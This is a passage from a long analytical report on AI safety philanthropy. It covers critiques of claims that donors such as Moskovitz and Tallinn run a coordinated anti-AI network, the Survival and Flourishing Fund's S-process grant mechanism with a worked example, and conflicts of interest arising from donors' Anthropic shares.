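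The largest totals are misleading, though. Of the $5.9 billion that the Bull Moose Project counts as spent, $3.9 billion is everything that Coefficient Giving has ever granted, including for malaria prevention and farm animals. Yet the Bull Moose Project's president, Buzzetti, describes about $6 billion as spending "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes" in the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*. About 86% of the headline figure has not been spent yet, and most of that is shares that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away. The summary attributes giving 99.8% of political donations to Democrats to the whole network of donors, but the press release attributes it to Anthropic's founders, board and employees. Both could be true, but a mistake is more likely.

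Pirate Wires published a similar figure in July 2026: $1.25 billion from six EA-aligned grantmakers in 2025. Coefficient Giving alone directed over $1 billion across all its causes that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so a large part of the $1.25 billion can't have gone to AI.

### Shared funders and coordination

It is harder to show that the groups coordinate, because people who know each other and share a funder often say similar things without planning to, but there is some direct evidence. Weiss-Blatt points out, in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. Politico also obtained an April 2023 email in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher with ties to EA, shared a plan for licensing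 advanced AI. He said he had sent it to about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan wasn't final.

Wang relies more on the backgrounds of the people involved. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016, and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation. Another, Steven Adler, gave money to a political committee that Anthropic indirectly funds. These connections are real, but none of them shows that a donor asked for the letter. AI safety is a small field, and anyone who has worked in it for ten years will probably have similar ones.

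The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), also fits the theory badly. Its 1,386 signatories worked for the AI companies, and Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, two of OpenAI's founders, were among those who added comments. A donor who could get so many of these people to sign something they didn't believe would have extraordinary power over the industry. The letter also asks for less than Wang suggests. It requests an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, so that governments and companies have the option, but it doesn't ask anyone to use them yet.

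The supposed members of the network have been attacking each other. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports on the "MisAnthropic Statement", which critics of Anthropic published just before the company went public in November 2026. The statement has links to the Center for AI Safety, which received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and its signatories include Beff Jezos, the online name of effective accelerationism's best-known advocate. If Moskovitz were directing the groups he funds, it would be odd for one of them to be linked to an attack on a company he had invested in. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, calls the split between Anthropic and the safety movement "acrimonious".

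A similar dispute arose over legislation. When a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked that autumn, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so many state laws. Mowshowitz had helped decide which groups should get Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money that year. So donors have paid for some coordination, but they don't seem able to stop the groups from quarrelling over the issues those groups care about most.

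### Whether the campaigns caused the distrust

Even a well-coordinated network might have no effect on public opinion. Sacks's evidence that it did is the gap in opinion between China and the United States, but this is weak evidence because the two countries differ in far more than the number of AI safety charities. The Chinese government promotes AI and controls what the press can publish about it, and many Chinese people have seen their living standards rise quickly alongside new technology. The survey method may also account for some of the gap. Sacks's figures match those from an Ipsos survey that Stanford University's AI Index included in 2025. Ipsos questions people online, and its Chinese respondents tend to be richer, more urban and better educated than the Chinese population as a whole.

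Other results from the same survey weaken Sacks's argument. Only 40% of Canadians and 36% of the Dutch saw more benefit than harm in AI, so Americans were no more pessimistic than people in countries with far fewer safety groups. The American figure had also risen four percentage points since 2022, when it should have fallen if propaganda was working. To make his case, Sacks would need to show that opinion worsened when or where donors spent the money, or that people who saw the campaigns became more afraid than similar people who didn't.

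Surveys by the Pew Research Center give a slightly better test, because they follow one country over time. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. ChatGPT was spreading during those months, but donor-funded groups also organised the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, so the timing can't show how much each contributed. The figure then hardly moved, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, although safety groups kept campaigning. If their campaigns were the main cause, concern would probably have kept growing.

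The claim can also be tested against what people say they fear. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears "are not the ones the billionaires talk about", and mentioned cheating, bias and job loss. Adelstein defends the movement and cited no survey, but the polls largely support him. In 2025 Pew found that 56% of American adults were very or extremely concerned about AI leading to job losses, compared with 25% of AI experts, and 66% of adults were that concerned about people getting inaccurate information. Safety donors didn't need to invent either worry. Still, fear of catastrophe is also common when pollsters ask about it directly. In May 2023, weeks after the pause letter, 61% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation. Some of them had probably picked up the idea from the letter or from news coverage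 of it.

For most of its history the movement avoided frightening the public about AI, and Weiss-Blatt has collected some of the best evidence for this. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* she quotes years of forum posts in which effective altruists advised each other to talk to outsiders about malaria nets and leave AI for later. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Weiss-Blatt considers this a deception of donors and recruits, and some of the quotations are damning, but they show people hiding their fear of AI from the public at the time rather than spreading it.

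Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, also put more faith in quiet work. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, as lukeprog, that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from people working for years behind the scenes rather than from "splashy public communications". He gave chip export controls and companies' own safety policies as examples. The remark supports Politico's account of influence inside institutions over Sacks's account of a publicity campaign.

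More recently, donors have also paid to reach the public. In April, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on the use of social media influencers to spread warnings about AI, a newer strategy than funding elite institutions. Coefficient Giving declined to comment. Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other donors fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News and pays their salaries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Readers should know who pays these reporters. But these efforts are too recent, or too small compared with everything else people read about AI, to explain an attitude that half of Americans already held in 2023.

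The biggest wave of alarm so far began with an employee rather than a charity, when Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the companies in September 2026 of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Safety groups had spent years developing the arguments people now encountered, and some no doubt helped spread the story. But the estimates were shocking mainly because they came from people who build the technology. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the July incident themselves, so donors did not invent that either.

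### Who would gain from the rules

Critics disagree about whom the donors are helping. Sacks says they are sabotaging American industry. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the industry benefits, because talk of future catastrophes keeps regulators busy while present harms continue. The two views are compatible if the rules hurt most AI companies but help the few that can afford to comply. In 2023, Raji worried that licensing would do this. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs specifically on companies that "already have vast resources", and so give smaller competitors an advantage.

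Both have a point, because they are thinking of different rules. A reporting duty that applies only to the largest developers, such as California's SB 53, does not affect a startup until it grows very large. Under a licensing rule, a newcomer would need permission before it could challenge the leaders. Alstott and several other experts with Open Philanthropy funding did recommend licensing, so Raji's concern was reasonable. But Anthropic, the company that critics expected to profit most, was not asking for it. Jack Clark, one of its founders, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

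It is also unclear what Moskovitz would gain personally. He told Politico that he would put any returns from his investment in Anthropic back into philanthropy. That removes the ordinary profit motive, but a higher Anthropic share price would also leave more money for safety groups, including some that evaluate the company.

### Moskovitz's answers

Moskovitz had addressed much of this a month before Sacks's post, in an October 2025 interview with Ben Thompson of Stratechery. Thompson is critical of effective altruism but does not think Moskovitz is running a plot. He objects that effective altruists underrate competition. He thinks no regulator would be wise enough to control AI well, and that competing AI systems that keep each other in check are a more plausible safeguard.

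Moskovitz replied, as he usually did, that effective altruists are too divided to be held to one set of proposals. Thompson objected that if you give them millions, "you're sort of enabling the whole lot of them". Moskovitz compared this to accusing someone of giving money to Antifa, a loose collection of anti-fascist activists. "We give particular orgs money to do particular things that we think are justified", he said.

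This is a good answer to the claim that the groups act in concert. It doesn't fully answer Thompson, because Open Philanthropy had also spent years paying for the movement to grow, and a donor who does that bears some responsibility for what the new members do. Moskovitz had held himself to a stricter standard in 2024, when he stopped funding whole areas because he felt responsible for whatever his money led to. That standard is hard to reconcile with answering only for the stated purpose of each grant a year later.

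Moskovitz did accept responsibility for one contested policy. He said Open Philanthropy was "involved in the chip exports", meaning the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and acknowledged that Thompson might legitimately disagree with him about them. Thompson thought the Biden administration had believed the safety advocates too readily and used a weapon against China that works only once. If powerful AI takes another 10 to 30 years, he argued, America will have damaged the relationship for little benefit. Moskovitz said he didn't know how long it would take, but that it was worth acting now because it might come soon. Thompson admitted he could be wrong about the timing. Nine months later, *Pacing the Frontier* said the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which makes Moskovitz's view of the timing more plausible but doesn't settle whether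 export controls were the right response.

Moskovitz also played down his foundation's power. He said that most of its efforts had "gotten nowhere" and that when people complained about a patchwork of AI regulations, he thought, "Can we have one first?" He was exaggerating, since California's governor had signed SB 53 eleven days before the interview and the export controls were a major policy. But he is right that an organisation with the influence Sacks describes would have got more laws passed by then.

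Moskovitz's most original argument was that safety is good for the industry. Thompson asked whether he was contradicting himself by wanting Asana to adopt AI aggressively while being the biggest donor to AI safety. Moskovitz said the contradiction was only superficial, because in the long run the industry would get further by slowing down somewhat. He expected "something pretty bad" to happen, and thought the reaction would hurt both Asana and the AI laboratories. Earlier in the conversation, Thompson had made the opposite case for customer-service software, saying that a company that releases an imperfect bot will make embarrassing mistakes but will learn from them and get to a good product sooner. Moskovitz answered that mistakes in business software are expensive, and that a company may give up on AI altogether after a bad first experience. He would start with the easiest customer requests,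 check the results constantly, and give the system more freedom only as it proved reliable.

Thompson's argument is sound for mistakes that a company can survive and correct, so how well it applies to AI depends on how many of AI's mistakes will be like that. The July 2026 incident bears out part of Moskovitz's prediction. Wang notes that within two days of the disclosure, members of Congress from both parties had put forward bills, including one to require a "kill switch" for AI systems. The accident brought demands for restraint that years of lobbying had not, but these are not yet the chilling effect that Moskovitz expected.

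Thompson then asked whether safety advocates had raised false alarms. His example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019, partly at the urging of people who later founded Anthropic. By 2025 this caution looked quaint. Moskovitz said the criticism was a misunderstanding, because researchers had never feared that GPT-2 would take over and saw it instead as "the starting gun" for a race. Some of them may have thought so privately, but OpenAI said publicly at the time that people might misuse the model, for example to produce fake news, and that is the warning sceptics remember as a false alarm.

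Moskovitz also questioned whether his critics were sincere. He said some of their rhetoric surprised him so much that he couldn't tell "whether you believe this or if this is just like a tactic". This is his weakest argument, because neither side's motives can show how dangerous AI is. Sacks and Andreessen do have investments that regulation could harm, but Moskovitz was an investor in Anthropic, and his opponents make the same charge against him. Adelstein gave the better reply, telling Roytburg that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against" a serious risk.

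Moskovitz's account of his own history is more convincing evidence of his sincerity. He had been investing in AI since 2012 and at first dismissed the danger as science fiction. He assumed that developers would keep a powerful system off the internet and switch it off if anything went wrong. Then he watched companies connect their models to the internet straight away, and saw somebody build "ChaosGPT", an AI agent with the goal of destroying the world. He also reviewed predictions he had written down about what language models would never be able to do, and found he'd been "totally wrong". Effective altruists did influence him by introducing him to the idea that AI could be dangerous, but he took years to accept it.

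Open Philanthropy answered Sacks much more blandly the following month. A spokesman told Roytburg that the organisation believed in technological progress, that AI had "enormous potential" but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. He added that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The statement rejects the image of a doomsday cult but omits the two stronger objections to Sacks, that his poll doesn't show what he says it does and that the groups often oppose each other.

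By late 2026 Moskovitz was expressing more alarm than his foundation had. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times article about several social media posts in which he worried that AI, and Anthropic in particular, was advancing too quickly for society to control. He was already saying in 2025 that the industry should go slower, so these posts and his grant to PauseAI Global were not a reversal, but at that time he presented a slower pace as good business.

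## Giving through advisers: Jaan Tallinn's grant rounds

A donor who is tired of answering for every grant could let someone else choose the grants, though Moskovitz's team thought it naive to expect that this would spare him the blame. Since 2019, Jaan Tallinn has given away a large part of his money in roughly this way, through SFF and its changing group of advisers. SFF calls the method the S-process, short for "Simulation Process", because the advisers and the funder can simulate many ways of dividing the money before anyone spends it.

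### How a round works

Tallinn starts by choosing the advisers. For the second round of 2021, he chose six from a list of candidates, partly at random, while aiming for a variety of views and a mix of new and returning people. The 2024 and 2025 rounds each had twelve. The advisers look through the applications and declare any conflicts of interest. An adviser with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant, but can't join the discussion or give the applicant money.

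Each adviser then estimates how useful money would be to each applicant by entering the value of the first dollar and the total at which another dollar would do no good. The value falls in a straight line between those two points unless the adviser chooses a curve. With a straight line, if the first dollar is worth *a* and the total is *m*, the next dollar to an applicant that already has *x* dollars is worth *a* × (1 − *x*/*m*). Only comparisons within one adviser's list matter, so an adviser gains nothing by multiplying every value by ten.

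The advisers meet several times to discuss the applicants, and the software shows where they disagree. They keep revising their numbers until the end of the last meeting. The software then goes round the advisers, each time moving $1,000 from one adviser's share to the applicant whose next dollar that adviser values most, taking into account what the other advisers have already given.

Tallinn delegates most of the judging to advisers, whom he rates much as they rate the applicants. He enters a curve for each adviser that sets how much money they will direct. In the 2021 round, the most influential adviser directed about twice as much as the least influential. Tallinn keeps the final decision. He can adjust the final amounts, and according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), funders can make grants that the process didn't recommend.

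### An example with two advisers

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts two advisers, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $150,000. A research lab, a think tank and a documentary film have applied. Ana loves the film, but Ben thinks it is worthless. The table shows how much each adviser values the next dollar given to each applicant, depending on how much the applicant already has. All the numbers are invented.

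| Adviser and applicant | Has $0 | Has $50,000 | Has $100,000 | Has $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: film | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana: lab | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ana: think tank | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben: film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: lab | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben: think tank | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

To keep the arithmetic short, let the software hand out $50,000 at a time. (Steps of $1,000 would lead to about the same result.)

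1. Ana's first $50,000 goes to the film, which she values at 10.
2. Ben's first $50,000 goes to the lab, also at 10.
3. Ana now values the film at 8 and the lab, which Ben has just funded, at only 6. The film gets another $50,000.
4. Ben values the lab at 8 and the think tank at 7, so the lab gets another $50,000.
5. Ana still prefers the film, at 6, to the lab and the think tank, both at 4.
6. For Ben the lab has dropped to 6, so his last $50,000 goes to the think tank, at 7.

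The film gets $150,000, the lab $100,000 and the think tank $50,000. Half the budget goes to a project that one of the two advisers considers worthless. If every grant had needed both advisers' approval, the film would have got nothing. If the software had averaged their values, it would have got $50,000. The funder can get the same result by trusting Ana less. If she directs $50,000 and Ben $250,000, the film gets $50,000, the lab $150,000 and the think tank $100,000.

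The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) wants its process to favour applicants that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that everybody finds acceptable. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows a recommendation of $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, a nonprofit that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. Three of the twelve advisers accounted for $1,002,000 of this, and a separate group of six for $12,000. The split was similar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with $1,561,000 from the same three advisers and $46,000 from the six. But two of the six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run that institute, so conflict-of-interest rules probably explain some of the gap.

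Since 2024 the software has also created an artificial adviser, the "synthetic mean recommender", whose valuations are the average of the other advisers'. In 2025 its allocations came to $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. They included nothing for PIBBSS, but $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a research group that several advisers liked.

### Tracks, quick grants and matching pledges

In 2024 SFF added two smaller panels of three advisers each. The Freedom Track covers AI that concentrates authority in governments or companies, and its advisers look for projects that protect free speech, privacy, private property and the right of territories to govern themselves. The Fairness Track covers AI that enriches a few people at everyone else's expense. Its advisers, who have included Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, look for work on monopolies, discrimination and the interests of poorer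 countries.

These labels have influenced the grants less than one might expect, because all the advisers can fund applicants from any track. SFF had estimated that each of the two small panels would direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025. The Freedom advisers directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the main panel, and the Fairness advisers directed $1.8 million. Yet only $1.11 million of the round's money went to applicants that had asked for consideration under freedom alone, so the Freedom panel had in effect become a second main panel. SFF hasn't said why the two small panels directed such different amounts, but Tallinn's weighting of the advisers is one likely reason.

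A full round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a group that is about to run out of money. SFF therefore makes faster "speculation grants", which the later round pays for retroactively, according to Longterm Wiki. If the advisers recommend a larger amount, SFF pays the difference. If they recommend less, the applicant keeps the speculation grant. In 2024 a laboratory at the Australian National University had already been promised $480,000 when the advisers put its value at $32,000, and it was still due the larger sum. Speculation grants also help screen applicants, since over 95% of the applications that advisers evaluated in past rounds had received one.

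In 2025 Tallinn began offering matching pledges, in which he promises to match other people's donations at a set rate, up to a limit. Applicants can choose whether to take part, and those who do get a better score because the software counts the outside money that the pledge should attract. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) described this as an experiment to encourage wider fundraising, because SFF's money was "getting ridiculously contested". A matching pledge is a gentler way to bring in other donors than Moskovitz's withdrawal, since the group already has the offer while it looks for them, but it still loses the matching money if it can't find any.

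### From $2 million to $64 million

SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity Tallinn had funded. The mathematician Andrew Critch, who co-founded that charity, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop the S-process. The figures below for 2019 to 2024 are totals of the rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

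| Year | Total for the year's rounds | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million | One round |
| 2020 | $5.4 million | Two rounds |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | Two rounds |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | Two rounds |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | Two rounds, with $9.6 million that Lightspeed Grants organised |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | Main round, and $4.1 million for safeguards in AI chips |
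| 2025 | $34.9 million | One round, with $9.7 million in matching pledges |
| 2026 | $63.6 million | Main round only, with about $29 million from Moskovitz |

The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, also supplied some of this money in late 2023, before Moskovitz joined, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). Without Moskovitz's share, the 2026 total would be about $35 million, almost the same as in 2025. The 2025 figure could also be too high, because groups collect the matching pledges only if they raise enough elsewhere.

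Tallinn has said that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on SFF's grant page, so the totals understate his giving. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn (2020) committed to a minimum level of giving for five years, tied to the price of ether, the currency of Buterin's Ethereum network. The minimum for 2024 was $42 million, or 20,000 times the year's lowest price of $2,100, and he reported grants of $51 million. He has named crypto prices and a shortage of ready cash among the reasons the rounds aren't larger. Even so, every round since late 2022 has exceeded the top of SFF's estimate.

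### What the 2026 round paid for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant list covers well over a hundred projects. One of Tallinn's largest commitments was to METR, which measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete on their own. METR gets $775,000 outright and up to $1,426,000 more if other donors contribute. The AI Futures Project, best known for a detailed scenario of how AI might get out of control, gets $1,305,000. Tallinn also gave $1,017,000 to PauseAI Global, twice as much as Moskovitz gave, and a small grant to its German branch.

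These three groups do very different things. METR publishes measurements that AI companies cite, while PauseAI organises protests against those companies. A single programme officer might hesitate to fund both, because the protests could make it harder for METR to work with the companies. In the S-process, each group needs only one adviser who values it highly.

The advisers have also supported groups on the American right. SFF recommended $518,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation in 2024 and $777,000 in 2025, and Tallinn's share of the think tank's 2026 grant was $254,000. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that promotes marriage, gets $295,000. These sums are a small part of the total, but they are hard to reconcile with the Bull Moose Project's description of a donor network that works for Democrats. The Fairness advisers gave the Foundation for American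 Innovation nothing in 2024 or 2025, so it would have received no grant in those years if SFF had required its panels to agree.

Some grants on the list have little obvious connection with AI, including $250,000 for promoting self-governing jurisdictions, $70,000 for the Earth Species Project, which studies animal communication, and $21,000 for a history of Leverage Research, a controversial organisation with ties to the rationalists. SFF also planned three rounds for 2026 on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million for each. Tallinn can spread his money over more causes than Moskovitz felt able to, because the advisers for each round study the causes for him.

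### What Tallinn wants

SFF tells advisers what Tallinn's priorities are but leaves them free to fund other things. His priorities for AI policy are mostly about restraint. They include certification of data centres, speed limits, laws making companies liable for the harm they cause, labelling requirements, committees with veto power, and a global off-switch that would let governments shut down AI systems in an emergency. Most of these measures would be binding, consistent with his view after the OpenAI crisis that voluntary governance is fragile.

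His public statements have become more demanding since the 2023 pause letter. In October 2025, according to doc.surf's *jaan tallinn*, he signed a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it.

Some of the grants fit these priorities closely, because they support technology without which a government could hardly enforce a speed limit on AI. The special 2024 round funded research on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms inside AI chips that could enforce rules about how the chips are used or show that an owner is following them. The 2026 list includes $274,000 from Tallinn for TamperSec, which works on hardware security for the same purpose.

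Tallinn still supports voluntary measures. He has contributed to the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The home page of the Survival and Flourishing Fund also advertises a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect each other's security under independent supervision. Tallinn would pay the first $5 million, then add one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million. The companies could presumably withdraw from such inspections, but inspectors might develop methods that a later law could require.

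In a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic told Tallinn that his priorities were too soft. The critic expected AI companies to go along with complicated schemes such as data-centre certification, find the loopholes, and undermine the schemes once they were no longer useful. The critic also thought that veto committees would give a false sense of security, because companies had repeatedly ignored or restructured the boards meant to supervise them, and that it would be better to fund local campaigns against new data centres, which already had public support. Tallinn thanked the critic and admitted that his list was over a year old and "in bad need of an update". The point about committees is strong and close to Tallinn's own view of the OpenAI board, since a veto committee would need legal powers that the board never had.

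### Objections to the method

Mowshowitz, who has advised on several rounds, wrote a long critique after his first, in 2021. He praised his fellow advisers but thought the process rewarded the wrong things, including asking for a lot of money. If an applicant can use $200,000, and the value of each extra dollar falls at a constant rate to zero at that amount, the next dollar after $100,000 is worth half as much as the first. If the applicant persuades the adviser that it could use $400,000, that same dollar seems to be worth three-quarters as much as the first. Groups therefore do better if they exaggerate how much they can spend, and may then feel obliged to spend it.

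Advisers can also gain by misstating their own values. Suppose that Ben, in the example above, pretends to see no value in the lab. His whole $150,000 then goes to the think tank, and Ana, seeing the lab unfunded, gives it $50,000 of hers. By Ben's true values, the four steps he cares about are worth 10, 7, 6 and 5, for a total of 28, up from 25 when he was honest. Mowshowitz believed that his colleagues resisted this temptation, and an adviser who is too obvious about it may not be invited back. But the software can't detect false valuations, so the process depends on advisers acting in good faith.

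A more serious objection concerns grants that do harm. If any one of twelve people can fund a project, the most optimistic of them decides, and that person has often misjudged it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. In the 2021 round the software did not distinguish between an adviser who considered a project useless and one who considered it dangerous. Mowshowitz suggested letting advisers enter negative values, and funding the applicants that most of them supported before dividing up the rest of the money. The artificial average adviser partly implements the second idea. Tallinn accepts that the problem is real. He wrote in the LessWrong discussion that uncertainty about whether a grant helps or harms "sucks", and that advisers keep coming back to it.

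Mowshowitz also complained that the advisers had too little time. Some applicants got hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars after very little investigation, and advisers relied on what they had already heard about people. Most of the $9.6 million in that round went to organisations with "effective altruism" in their branding, although SFF has no formal link to the movement. This has changed somewhat. In 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism got only $12,000, for its AI events team. But the advisers still come largely from the field they are judging (Beth Barnes, who advised in 2021, later founded METR), and recusal can't stop them from trusting people they already know.

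One complaint from 2021, that there was more money than good applicants, no longer applies. Mowshowitz thought then that any of the advisers, acting alone, would have returned a substantial part of the money. Applicants now compete for it, so a weak grant is more likely to displace a better one, and the lack of time to investigate does more harm. Other donors have copied the method anyway. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, Habryka's Lightcone Commons uses it but plans to run four rounds a year and take up less of everyone's time.

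### Whether advisers protect the funder

Tallinn's experience mostly supports Moskovitz's team, who doubted that a donor could escape blame by delegating. SFF's list names Tallinn as the source of every grant he pays for, and critics such as Weiss-Blatt and Tan focus on who funded a grant rather than who recommended it. The doc.surf article credits Tallinn with $482,000 for a foundation run by Simone and Malcolm Collins, who want people to have more children. Someone who dislikes the Collinses is unlikely to ask whether an adviser chose them.

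The arrangement protects the advisers better than it protects Tallinn. Three of the twelve advisers stayed anonymous in 2025. Advisers can also publicly disown a grant, which SFF marks with an asterisk. In 2024, a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, carried two asterisks. Tallinn has no equivalent way to disown a grant he pays for. Until 2021, an adviser who objected to a grant could also keep it off the public list. That year's advisers unanimously gave up this right because anyone who didn't use it would have seemed to approve.

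Tallinn has a better public image than Moskovitz. TIME put him on its 2026 list of leading philanthropists, as Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) reports. His better image may have little to do with the S-process, since he also gives far less to AI safety than Moskovitz and has no prominent role in American party politics.

Delegation may protect the grants more than it protects the funder. In an SFF round, a group that most people find embarrassing can still get money if one adviser is convinced. Habryka thought that Open Philanthropy's staff, by contrast, had become too cautious because they feared embarrassing Moskovitz. Lightcone, which had lost Open Philanthropy's support, got $513,500 in SFF's 2024 round and $1,311,000 in 2025. The protection is incomplete because advisers also have reputations. In 2021, Mowshowitz noticed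 that advisers became wary of applicants with awkward associations, and he advised groups that wanted funding to avoid making people uncomfortable.

Using advisers also doesn't settle questions about Tallinn's own roles and investments. In late 2023 he sat on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023). The two largest recommendations SFF published in its 2024 round were $1,621,000 for the center's political arm and $1,146,000 for the center itself. The advisers may well have chosen those amounts on the merits, but they were spending the money of a man who had helped govern the center. His early investment in Anthropic, which no adviser chose, also gives him a financial interest in one of the companies he wants governments to restrain.

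## Owning shares in a company one warns about

In early December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless people kept AI under control. He wanted companies to stop training new models, though the public could keep using existing ones. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Yet Anthropic made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), published a week earlier.

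A person has a conflict of interest when they must make judgements on behalf of other people or a cause and have another interest that could distort those judgements. The conflict exists even if their judgement stays sound and their intentions are good, so pointing it out is not an accusation of dishonesty.

Shares in an AI company can create such a conflict for a safety donor in several ways. The donor may keep the profits. A foundation may own the shares, so the donor gets no richer but has more to give away. Or the groups the donor supports may come to rely on the money, so that a fall in the share price threatens their salaries even though they own no shares. A donor who gives the shares to charity gives up the personal profit, but the charity still gains when the price rises, and its grantees may depend on the company more than before.

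### How the stakes grew

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to Nolan. In early 2021, Dario Amodei approached Tallinn, who had already invested in DeepMind, about investing in Anthropic. Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested. Moskovitz served as a board observer too, a role that allows attending meetings but not voting.

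In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the New York Times that they had done this to avoid profiting personally from selling the stock, but he would not name the nonprofit. The newspaper, whose report Jacobine reposted, put the stake's value in November 2026 only at "billions of dollars". The commentator Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), says that Good Ventures owns the shares and that their value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass is a hostile critic, but a fifteenfold rise is plausible given how fast Anthropic grew.

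Tallinn is not known to have made a similar transfer. His 2020 giving pledge was tied to the price of ether, so it did not require him to give away what he made from Anthropic.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the share sale and another $26 billion from a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

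### The earlier grant to OpenAI

Moskovitz had already helped one AI company that later alarmed him. In 2017, Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI a $30 million grant over three years, which came with a board seat for Karnofsky. The grant brought no shares, but there was a personal conflict of interest, which Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI.

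Moskovitz told critics on the Effective Altruism Forum that OpenAI would have started without the grant. He had first reviewed some of the correspondence and discussed it with Karnofsky. He concluded that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised outside capital and created its for-profit company before 2019. He hoped that the grant had "actually slowed acceleration".

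His critics' main objection was that OpenAI attracted a billion dollars in 2019 because it had impressive research to show, and that without the grant it might have had less to show. Moskovitz replied that OpenAI would then only have needed to raise another $30 million, at whatever valuation investors would accept, and could have done so with much weaker results. In theory it could also have drawn on the "up to $1B" that its original funders, including Musk, had pledged. One critic called the funding of machine-learning research "pretty messy and unpredictable". Moskovitz, who had watched many funding rounds as a director of the AI laboratory Vicarious, thought that investors backed machine-learning companies as readily as other startups if the founders had good records.

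Others suggested that OpenAI would not have given up a board seat unless it badly needed the money. He said that large early backers normally got seats, and that Altman's attitude had been closer to "no worries if not".

Moskovitz makes a good case that OpenAI would have existed anyway, but he is less convincing about how fast it would have progressed. The original funders gave far less than they had pledged, so OpenAI could not count on that money. OpenAI also built its first two GPT models while the grant was running, and the grant presumably paid for some of that work. If OpenAI could easily do without the money, as Altman's relaxed attitude suggests, the money can't have bought much influence. Moskovitz said Karnofsky got the leadership to spend time on safety, but the New York Times reports that Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business.

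### The case for investing

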